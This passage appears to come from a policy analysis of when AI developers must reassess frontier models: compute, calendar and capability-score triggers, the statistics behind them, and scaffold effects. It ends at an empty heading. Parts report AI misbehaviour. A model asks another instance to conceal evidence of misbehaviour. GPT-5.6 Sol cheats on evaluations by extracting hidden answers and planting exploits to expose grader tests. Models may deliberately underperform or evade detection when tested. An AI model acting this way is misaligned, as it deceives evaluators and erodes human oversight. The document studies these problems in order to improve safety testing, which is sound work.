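To compare a compute trigger with a calendar trigger, one needs to know how fast effective compute grows. If it grows steadily by a factor of g each year, it takes

t = 12 × ln k / ln g

months to grow by a factor of k. Suppose that a developer's training compute grows 5x a year and the efficiency of its methods 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, so a 4x increase takes about six months and a 2x increase about three.

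The table repeats the calculation for other assumed rates. The first and last come from an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In that illustration, compute and efficiency each triple in a year, and progress then doubles in speed, so the developer achieves two years' growth in one year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months to 2x | Months to 4x | Months to 6x |
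|---|---|---|---|
| 9x (compute 3x, efficiency 3x) | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 15x (compute 5x, efficiency 3x) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 30x (compute 5x, efficiency 6x) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 81x (the first case at double speed) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

If efficiency grows 6x a year instead of 3x, a 4x increase arrives after 4.9 months instead of 6.1. Doubling the growth rate shortens the wait by only a fifth, so errors in that rate affect the schedule fairly little.

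If compute grows 15x a year, it reaches Anthropic's 4x limit about every six months, half as often as the original three-month limit fell due. The three-month limit would therefore normally have prompted most of the testing, and the October 2024 change to six months roughly halved the minimum number of rounds a year. With a six-month limit, the two triggers fall due at about the same time. If compute grew 30x a year, the compute trigger would come first.

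In practice, effective compute grows less steadily than this. A developer may raise it tenfold in one large run and then hardly at all for months. This is a good reason to use both triggers. During the run, only a compute trigger is likely to prompt a test soon enough. An elapsed-time trigger is needed between runs, when staff improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning of a finished model.

The same formula gives the time available for testing. Anthropic's spare factor of 1.5 lasts 1.8 months if growth is 15x a year and 1.4 months if it is 30x. Its 2025 policy set a target of about a month for the tests and the decision that followed, which would just have fit within that time.

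### Why Anthropic tested less often and dropped its buffer

In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and the company extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the policy's own changelog, Anthropic added that the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

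A three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval between assessments. A better reason, also found in the log, is that some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic did not blame the schedule for this, and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models. Still, testing thoroughly twice a year might reveal an ability that weaker tests would miss even if they were run four times a year.

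The drawback of a longer interval is that effective compute grows more between assessments. At 15x a year, it roughly doubles in three months and grows 3.9-fold in six. Anthropic could have kept a quick automated check every three months and done thorough testing every six, much as OpenAI later did with its two levels of testing.

The 6x buffer, by contrast, failed because testers setting the warning line had to know how a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score, and nobody has yet built the dangerous model. Anthropic reported that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Under the new policy, it needed only informal estimates of how further training and research would change the results. Anthropic saw little immediate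 risk in this, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it conceded that numerical predictions might become necessary.

The change removed the original justification for the 4x interval. In 2023, Anthropic could argue that letting a model's training compute grow 4x between tests was acceptable because the warning came 6x early. From October 2024, it kept the 4x interval but no longer claimed to know how early the warning came.

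In 2023 Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer or more frequent tests, for instance after every 2x increase in compute. Instead, as its models became more capable, it tested on a longer schedule with no fixed buffer.

The 2025 version kept both of the 2024 triggers as its definition of "notably more capable". A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had gained 4x in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated since the last assessment. Anthropic said it measured elicitation gains in calendar time because it had no better measure. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order an assessment. Once Anthropic had approved its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3,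 it also had to review and reapprove them at least once a year.

### Risk Reports and off-cycle analyses

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and no multiple of effective compute triggers one. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. Anthropic must set out the threats, the evidence about each model and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

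Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of every model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

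Both depend on a judgement by Anthropic, and the 30 days run from that judgement, not from the start of internal use. If the company took two months to decide, the analysis could appear three months after internal use began. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether such judgements still seem reasonable, so a bad one should eventually come out, though only in the company's own account.

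Anthropic says it will not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this rule in version 3.4 so that its staff would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. If Anthropic had published a report on 8 December 2026 with a coverage date of 8 November, the day before it released Claude Fable 5.2, it could have left that model out. The next report would have been due by 8 June 2027, so customers could have used the model for almost seven months before a Risk Report covered it. In the meantime, they would have had its system card, and a separate analysis if Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable than its predecessors.

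Frequent releases make that last condition harder to apply. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a developer that releases a model every two months increases it by about 1.6x each time. Three such steps multiply to 3.9x, nearly enough to meet Anthropic's old trigger, yet the company might reasonably regard each one as modest. Under the old rule, Anthropic measured growth from the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, so small steps added up. Under version 3.4, it compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. If a short analysis in a system card is enough to reset the comparison, a series of small steps might never require an off-cycle analysis. The regular Risk Report would then be the main protection against gradual change, and it may come after three more releases.

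Anthropic has revised the policy more often than it is required to publish reports. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 3.3 changed the approach to off-cycle updates, and version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Anyone checking whether a report came out on time must first find out which version applied.

### Timing rules at other companies

Google DeepMind has also moved towards judging each change by its effects. It replaced its 2024 framework with new versions in February and September 2025 and on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, highlights a new concept in the latest version, the "material capability change assessment", which helps the company decide whether a new version of a model has gained meaningful new capabilities or performance. The commentary mentions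 no compute multiple or fixed interval for this assessment. The commentator finds the process easier to follow than before, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement and that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Its legal compliance framework requires it to decide within six months whether to update a report, which is a weaker commitment than a deadline for running a test.

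Microsoft, Meta and xAI are among the twelve companies with published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve such frameworks, including Microsoft's, against established practice in risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. According to the review, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has done what it promised. When reading any of these policies, it helps to check for a number or a date, the earlier model from which the company measures change, and the person who decides, since a promise to test "periodically" includes none of these.

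### Fixed numbers or judgement

A fixed number still applies when a launch date is near and everyone would prefer to skip a test. It also makes failure visible. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because it had set itself a deadline. No one could have identified a delay if it had promised only to test "when appropriate".

This advantage applies mostly to calendar limits, since anyone can compare publication dates. Anthropic's first Risk Report dates from February 2026, so a second was due by August, and a third will be due by February 2027 at the latest. A limit on effective compute is much harder for outsiders to check. They may be able to estimate how much raw computation a developer used, but not how efficient its methods were, and in the example above, whether the developer had to test depended on whether the efficiency figure was 1.5 or 1.2. Enforcing a compute trigger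 would require an auditor with access to the company's records.

The more serious objection to compute triggers is that reinforcement learning has made training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Anthropic defined effective compute by a model's performance after its first large training run, and planned to track it during that run. Reinforcement learning comes later and can greatly improve particular skills with comparatively little computation.

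Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.0 units of compute, then uses another 0.1 on reinforcement learning. If the new training is as efficient as the old, e is 1 and effective compute rises to 1.1, far below any company's trigger. But if the model now hacks as well as if it had been trained the old way with 4.0 units, the extra 0.1 had the effect of 3.0 units for hacking, so e was 30. Any single value of e will be wrong for some skill, and an average across many skills can hide a large jump in the one that matters. A compute trigger also misses new tools, as in the browsing case.

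Compute triggers also suited a time when developers mainly wanted to know how far a model was from a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains that until 2025 the company could rely on its models' limitations to be confident that they were safe to deploy. Once a model has crossed a threshold, safety depends on safeguards, and the amount of training it has had is a poor guide to whether those safeguards still work.

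Developers who use judgement can take all of this into account. In a hypothetical case in OpenAI's 2023 beta, staff discover a much better prompting technique, forecast that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level for cyber risk within six months, and ask for an urgent review. A compute limit would not have prompted that review, because the training plan had not changed. Anthropic made a related argument in 2024 when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It said that such tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

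However, relying on judgement leaves the decision with the developer, as the open wording of the laws does. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic argued its own earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports for their openness, especially about internal models, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

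Judgement is also becoming harder, even for people who want to get it right. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already responded to unreliable judgement with a simpler trigger, promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Applying that trigger still requires someone to decide what "clearly" means.

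The 2025 policy combined the two approaches sensibly. Its numerical thresholds set the deadline for a full assessment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could call for one sooner. Version 3.4 keeps this arrangement for time, with a six-month limit, but has no compute limit. That omission would matter most if progress sped up. In Anthropic's illustration of progress at double speed, effective compute grows 81x in a year, or 9x in six months. The old trigger would have required testing after 3.8 months, whereas the new policy would let Anthropic wait the full six unless it judged that a model had become significantly more capable. A compute limit would be a crude protection, but it would not depend on anyone noticing the change in time.

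The law may discourage companies from returning to numerical triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that promises a test every three months has plainly broken its promise if the test is three days late, while one that promises tests "as appropriate" has a defence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers can check the dates of Risk Reports, but they examine procedure, not substance, so they need not assess whether Anthropic was right to decide that a new model was not "significantly more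 capable".

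## Setting triggers by capability gains

Training compute and elapsed time are only indirect signs that a model can do more than before, but a developer can also test for new abilities directly. Under a capability trigger, the developer runs a set of quick tests on each new checkpoint and repeats the full assessment if scores have risen by more than a chosen amount since the last one. This can catch gains from reinforcement learning that a compute trigger misses. It also defines a phrase like "significantly more capable" in a way that other people can check. But scores vary by chance and sometimes stay flat while a model improves.

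### From a cheap test to a full assessment

The developer starts with its threat models and, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, links each one to tests of the abilities the threat depends on. Suppose the developer worries that unskilled criminals will use its model to break into company networks, and security experts advise that the hardest step for them is turning a known software flaw into a working exploit. The developer then needs an automatically graded test of exploit writing, so that it can test every checkpoint within hours. The test should also leave plenty of room above current scores and give similar results when the questions are reworded.

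The baseline is the score of the last model that had a full assessment. The developer has to record the test settings with it, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules, because a change in any of these can look like a change in the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task in its standard cyber tests. The limit understates what models can do, as AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but it keeps old and new results comparable. The baseline should stay fixed until the next full assessment so that small rises in the score add up.

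The closer a model is to a capability threshold, the smaller the gain that may call for a new assessment. The Frontier Model Forum considers a modest gain acceptable when the model is far below the threshold, because even a large measurement error would not mean the model was close to it. Many developers also set a fixed gain that triggers a fuller assessment however distant the threshold seems, in case a capability appears suddenly.

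In the earlier invented example, a model solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks, and its developer would act at 50. If past models gained about one task in the full assessment for every two points on the cheap test, a 10-point rise on the cheap test would suggest the model had reached 50. A trigger at 5 points would leave some margin. The assumed ratio between gains on the two tests is the weak part of this reasoning, because nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark gain translates into real-world ability.

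The developer then tests successive checkpoints, perhaps starting with a sample of the questions and running the whole set if the sample results are concerning. Some companies have begun building dashboards that show such indicators during training. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

When a checkpoint crosses the trigger, testers repeat the test and then try stronger elicitation. They may also use a version of the model that refuses less, since refusals can hide ability. They need to use the same methods on the baseline model, or they will mistake gains from better elicitation for gains from training. If both models improve equally, training did not cause the gain. The developer still has to reassess, because the old assessment underestimated the older model.

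### General indicators and tests of specific dangers

Some indicators measure general ability. The Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, which allows comparison between models tested on different benchmarks. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

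METR has used the time horizon to decide that a new model needed no fresh investigation of certain risks. It had already found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create dangers through automated AI research or through a model copying itself and escaping control. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, which was on trend. It also found no important changes to the model's tools, architecture or training incentives, and judged the model a low-risk improvement. However, the horizon could have been anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. A measurement this uncertain can be used to detect a large jump, but would be a poor basis for a trigger set at a doubling of the horizon.

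General indicators help developers notice a broad jump in capability that nobody had thought to test for, but they can easily miss a narrow one. For example, a simple average of twenty benchmark scores rises by only one point if the model gains 20 points on the one hacking benchmark and none on the others.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore uses a version of the index built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The version that Anthropic gave to selected partners that day was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. An earlier internal checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics who saw nothing special in Mythos Preview had been looking at results from the earlier checkpoint.

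Even this index is too broad for some purposes. Most of its benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploiting flaws but could not say how much better it was at finding them. A developer worried about the discovery of unknown flaws would need a separate trigger for that skill.

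Tests of ability, whether general or specific, also say nothing about how readily a model will do harm. The European Commission (2025) released six studies by outside experts, through its Joint Research Centre, on how to classify models under the AI Act. In one of them, Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes two triggers: one for capability, and another for harmful tendencies as measured by safety benchmarks. To save money, evaluators would apply them in two tiers:

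- Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability benchmarks, plus quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control.
- Models that pass a minimum level of capability, raise concerns in the quick tests, or are meant for a high-risk field go on to detailed safety benchmarks, for example on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Vanschoren wrote this to help regulators decide which models carry systemic risk, and it is not the Commission's position. Having two triggers suits reassessment well, because fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help an attacker without making it more able. The tiers are less suitable, because a developer that waits for capability to rise before running the detailed safety benchmarks would miss this loss of refusals. It would be better to run a small sample of safety questions on every checkpoint. Safety benchmarks are also less mature than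 capability benchmarks. Vanschoren describes those for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage, and recommends that experts review all of them about every six months.

A companion study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), proposes comparing an altered model's individual answers with the original model's, as well as comparing their overall ability. This could reveal changes that neither trigger would catch. Two checkpoints may both score 60 out of 100 while solving quite different questions, and the newer one may have gained the skill that matters. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limit for how much difference is too much, which they regard as a decision for law and policy.

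### Telling a gain from noise

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10.

The success rate doubled, but with only ten attempts per checkpoint, the counts alone do not establish a gain. If the two checkpoints were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.37 that the nine successes would split at least as unevenly as six to three, in either direction. That is far above the usual limit of 0.05. After a first result of 3 in 10, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 in 10 to get below that limit.

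A test this small would also usually miss a real improvement. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each checkpoint would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of a significant result. That many attempts would be expensive, since AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each.

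Other evidence makes a real gain more likely. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at it, an exact test that combines both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's broader cyber index also suggests a gain, but it is not independent evidence because it includes AISI's results on "The Last Ones". AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what frontier models can do.

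Counting only completed attacks also discards information, because an attempt that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 2. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, but its average of 16 steps can still be compared with the earlier checkpoint's average of 22. Recording how many steps each attempt completes often lets a developer detect a change with fewer attempts.

For ordinary question-and-answer tests, the cheapest remedy is more questions. Suppose one checkpoint scores 60% and the next 70%. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is

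√(0.6 × 0.4 / n + 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

where n is the number of questions. With 100 questions it is 6.7 points, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 23. With 400 questions it is 3.4 points, the plausible range is from 3 to 17, and the gain is clear.

If both checkpoints answer the same questions, the developer can do better by looking only at the questions that one checkpoint solved and the other missed. Suppose that on a 100-question test, the newer checkpoint solves 15 questions that the older one missed and misses 5 that the older one solved. If neither checkpoint is better, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.04, so even 100 questions may be enough. If the figures were 25 and 15, the gain would still be 10 points, but the probability would be about 0.15.

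Outsiders can seldom make these calculations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test that all three models took. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would have overturned its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

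### Weighing false alarms against missed changes

A significance test protects against claiming a gain that isn't there, but a developer has to decide whether to reassess before it can be sure. An assessor who starts by treating all success rates as equally likely for both checkpoints should conclude from AISI's results on "The Last Ones" that there is about a 90% probability that the newer one is better. This is consistent with the p of 0.37, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both checkpoints had the same success rate.

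Let q be the probability that a gain is real and large enough to matter, F the cost of an unnecessary assessment and M the cost of missing the change. The developer should reassess if

q × M > (1 − q) × F

If missing a change would be twenty times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, reassessment is worthwhile whenever q is above about 5%. No developer can put exact figures on M and F, but M is plainly larger when a missed change could lead to a serious attack and an unnecessary assessment would take a few weeks of testing. The Frontier Model Forum reasons the same way and says developers may err on the side of including too many models for further assessment.

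The trigger sets the balance between the two errors. The table gives approximate figures for a 400-question test with a baseline of 60%.

| Rise in score that calls for an assessment | False alarm when nothing has changed | Chance of missing a real 5-point gain | Chance of missing a real 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 19% | 28% | 2% |
| 5 points | 7% | 50% | 7% |
| 8 points | 1% | 81% | 28% |

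A 5-point trigger, which seemed suitable in the hacking example, would miss half of all real 5-point gains. The developer could lower the trigger to 3 points and accept more false alarms, or it could use more questions. It would need nearly 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a 5-point gain statistically significant.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of tests grows. If a developer runs ten independent indicators on each checkpoint, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off 40% of the time. A team that has to begin a two-week study after almost every other checkpoint will soon rush its studies or stop taking alarms seriously. Repeating the test with fresh questions, and starting the study only if the second result also passes the trigger, cuts the rate of false alarms from 40% to about 2.5%. But it also misses more real gains. If each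 test catches 80% of them, only 64% will pass both. Near a threshold, a careful developer would therefore limit access to the checkpoint after the first alarm, while it runs the second test.

### Why indicators fail

Indicators can also fail in ways that more questions won't fix. The most common failure is saturation, when scores are already near the maximum. MLCommons (2026) calls this failure "a quiet one" because the test keeps producing scores that gradually stop reflecting real risk. AISI's standard cyber tests include six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. A later model could be far better at long attacks without scoring any higher on these six tasks.

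The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether a model can use each of 898 real software flaws to run code of its choosing. Its creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow this in the default setting. A developer that saw a 62% score might think its model could still improve a lot on the benchmark, when the score may already be near the maximum.

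The usual response to saturation is a harder test. AISI, for example, is developing new simulated networks, some with active defenders. But a new test has no baseline, so before retiring the old test, the developer should run the new one on both the last fully assessed model and the new checkpoint.

Leaked questions cause a different error, because they can raise a model's score without making it more capable. Many benchmarks are public, and a developer may pick up copies in web data even if its policy forbids training on them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking the training data for test questions. Some test makers also keep some of their questions private. If a checkpoint gains 15 points on the public questions and 2 on the private ones, a leak is the most likely explanation. The developer still can't ignore the result, because a contaminated benchmark will also hide the next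 real gain.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which could keep its score below a trigger or make it appear safer than it is. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also reported incidents to METR in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

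METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use closely, sharing incidents, and not training the model against its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A fall in the rate of observed misbehaviour could be a reason to investigate. METR added that ordinary tests before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to evade detection, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

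The same evaluation shows how much a result can depend on scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark them. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

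- With cheating counted as failure, METR's standard rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- With the cheating attempts left out, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- With cheating counted as success, it was over 270 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, by the lowest figure, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If OpenAI had set a trigger at 24 hours, the model would have needed a full assessment under the other two rules but not under the standard one.

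None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with software engineering it didn't do. For a cyber indicator, though, getting hold of hidden tests is evidence of the relevant skill. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

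A developer can limit such disputes by choosing the scoring rule before it sees the results. Some developers write down their whole method in advance, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that flaws in a test often appear only while it is running, so a strict plan can do harm. If reasonable scoring rules disagree about whether a trigger has been passed, as they did here, the cautious course is to treat it as passed.

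### How early forecasts can warn

A developer that can forecast when a model will reach a capability threshold can prepare its safeguards and book outside experts in time. The simplest method is to extend a trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If a threshold is two doublings above the current level, the first estimate gives 16 months of warning and the second a little over 9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

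Epoch AI's index gives an idea of how late such a warning can be. A developer that had relied on the earlier trend and scheduled its full assessment for six months before it expected a model to reach Mythos Preview's level would have been about a month too late. The 90% interval for the model's lead over the trend is 3 to 13 months, so the assessment could have come anywhere from three months before the model to seven months after it.

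Forecasts from early checkpoints of a single model are no more dependable. The Frontier Model Forum calls the science of predicting capabilities "nascent" and finds it hard to extrapolate from early training to a finished model. It reports that some developers are trying tests with graded difficulty or partial credit, which can show progress before a model succeeds completely. On "The Last Ones", Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average before any model had finished the attack. That was a useful warning, but it couldn't be used to predict when a model would finish.

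Forecasts are therefore better for bringing an assessment forward than for putting one off. A developer has good reason to begin now if the trend suggests that a threshold is three months away. But even if the trend suggests two years, the developer still needs to test each checkpoint, because the trigger is meant to catch models that depart from the trend. METR's use of the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol has the same problem. The trend showed what to expect of a typical new model, but only a working measurement could have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol was typical.

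## Catching changes that need no new training

A developer that tests every new checkpoint will still miss changes to a model's tools, inference compute, safeguards or users, because these changes don't produce a new checkpoint. Fine-tuning by customers is a partial exception because it alters the weights, but the developer does not choose the training data and may never test the result.

### The compute-equivalent gain

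In an early attempt to compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each one into the extra training that would have had the same effect. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would have needed to perform as well as the improved one. If adding a tool has a CEG of 5, it raises the score as much as training with five times the compute would.

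One of their cases involves a verifier, a model that picks the best of many proposed solutions to a maths problem. Using 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points, while a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, getting those 8 points from compute alone would take 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much.

| Improvement | CEG on its best benchmarks | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
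|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | 0.1% | Same |
| Web browser | More than 13 | 0.01% | Same |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agents that share out tasks and learn from mistakes | More than 10 | None | 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the improvements had a CEG above 5. A developer that counted them towards Anthropic's old 4x trigger would have had to retest after most of them, even though the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

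The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the inventors of a technique may have chosen benchmarks on which it did well. A high CEG can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. Instruction fine-tuning, for example, had a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions but brought no gain on many other language tests. Developers now train frontier models to reason and use tools before release, so the models already have some of these gains, and there is no reason to expect that adding a browser to a 2026 model would help as much as 13 times the training compute.

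### Tools and the data they bring in

A developer chooses the tools in its own products, but customers who build on the model can connect others. The most direct way to test a tool's effect is to give the same weights the same tasks with and without it. Each kind of danger needs a separate test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. A browser accounted for much of the improvement in the biology version. The hacking version did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

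Search, connected files and memory also bring in new data. Users choose which files to connect, and strangers write the web pages, so the data can change every day without the developer releasing anything. To measure what the data adds, assessors can set questions that require combining several sources. They must also block pages that contain the answers, as Wallace and colleagues did for published solutions to their hacking challenges, because otherwise the model could score well just by looking up the answers.

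Some web pages contain instructions written to hijack the model, an attack called prompt injection. Assessors have to test for this by planting such instructions in pages and files and counting how often the model follows them, because tests of knowledge or skill will not reveal the danger.

### Scaffolds and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A scaffold determines what a model can remember, how it divides its work and when it tries again. These choices can greatly affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, published on the same day in September 2026, for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% in the "Standard" harness (another word for a scaffold), where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" harness, which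 preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

These are each harness's best results, from different reasoning settings. With both set to "high", the gap is wider, at 54.8% against 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

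The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 37 points on games with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which ARC Prize acknowledges do not represent the complexity of the real world. The games do not test safeguards or the model's ability to attack a network or make a weapon, so the gain does not show that the adapter made Astra more dangerous. Nor does it mean that the product had changed. The adapter uses features that OpenAI already provides in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the lower score understated what customers could already do. But a developer that had run its hacking tests in a harness that discards reasoning should suspect that its old assessment underestimated the model's abilities. That would be new knowledge about the model and a reason to reassess.

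Comparing scores from different harnesses also makes progress look larger than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison gave Astra a lead of about 92 points, but its lead in the Standard harness was about 55.

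Some scaffolds improve results partly by using more computation. This cannot explain the adapter's advantage, since it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses. But when *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared four scaffolds on the same benchmark, those with higher average scores also had higher average costs. Extra computation may have caused some of the gain, but higher scores may also have raised costs, because an agent that reaches more levels has more work to do. Assessors should record the tokens used along with each score.

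Cooperating agents need to be tested as a group, because testing one agent cannot show whether several could divide an attack between them. Comparing the group with a single agent that gets the same total number of tokens shows how much cooperation adds beyond the extra computation.

Scaffolds can affect a model's safety as well as its ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests six models directly and through three scaffolds, and argues that safety in one setting may not carry over to another. It cites a study of 750 tasks in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model, and researchers who searched for safer multi-agent scaffolds and improved safety by 79.4%. A developer should therefore repeat its refusal tests in any new scaffold, even one that adds no new tools.

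### How much more inference compute adds

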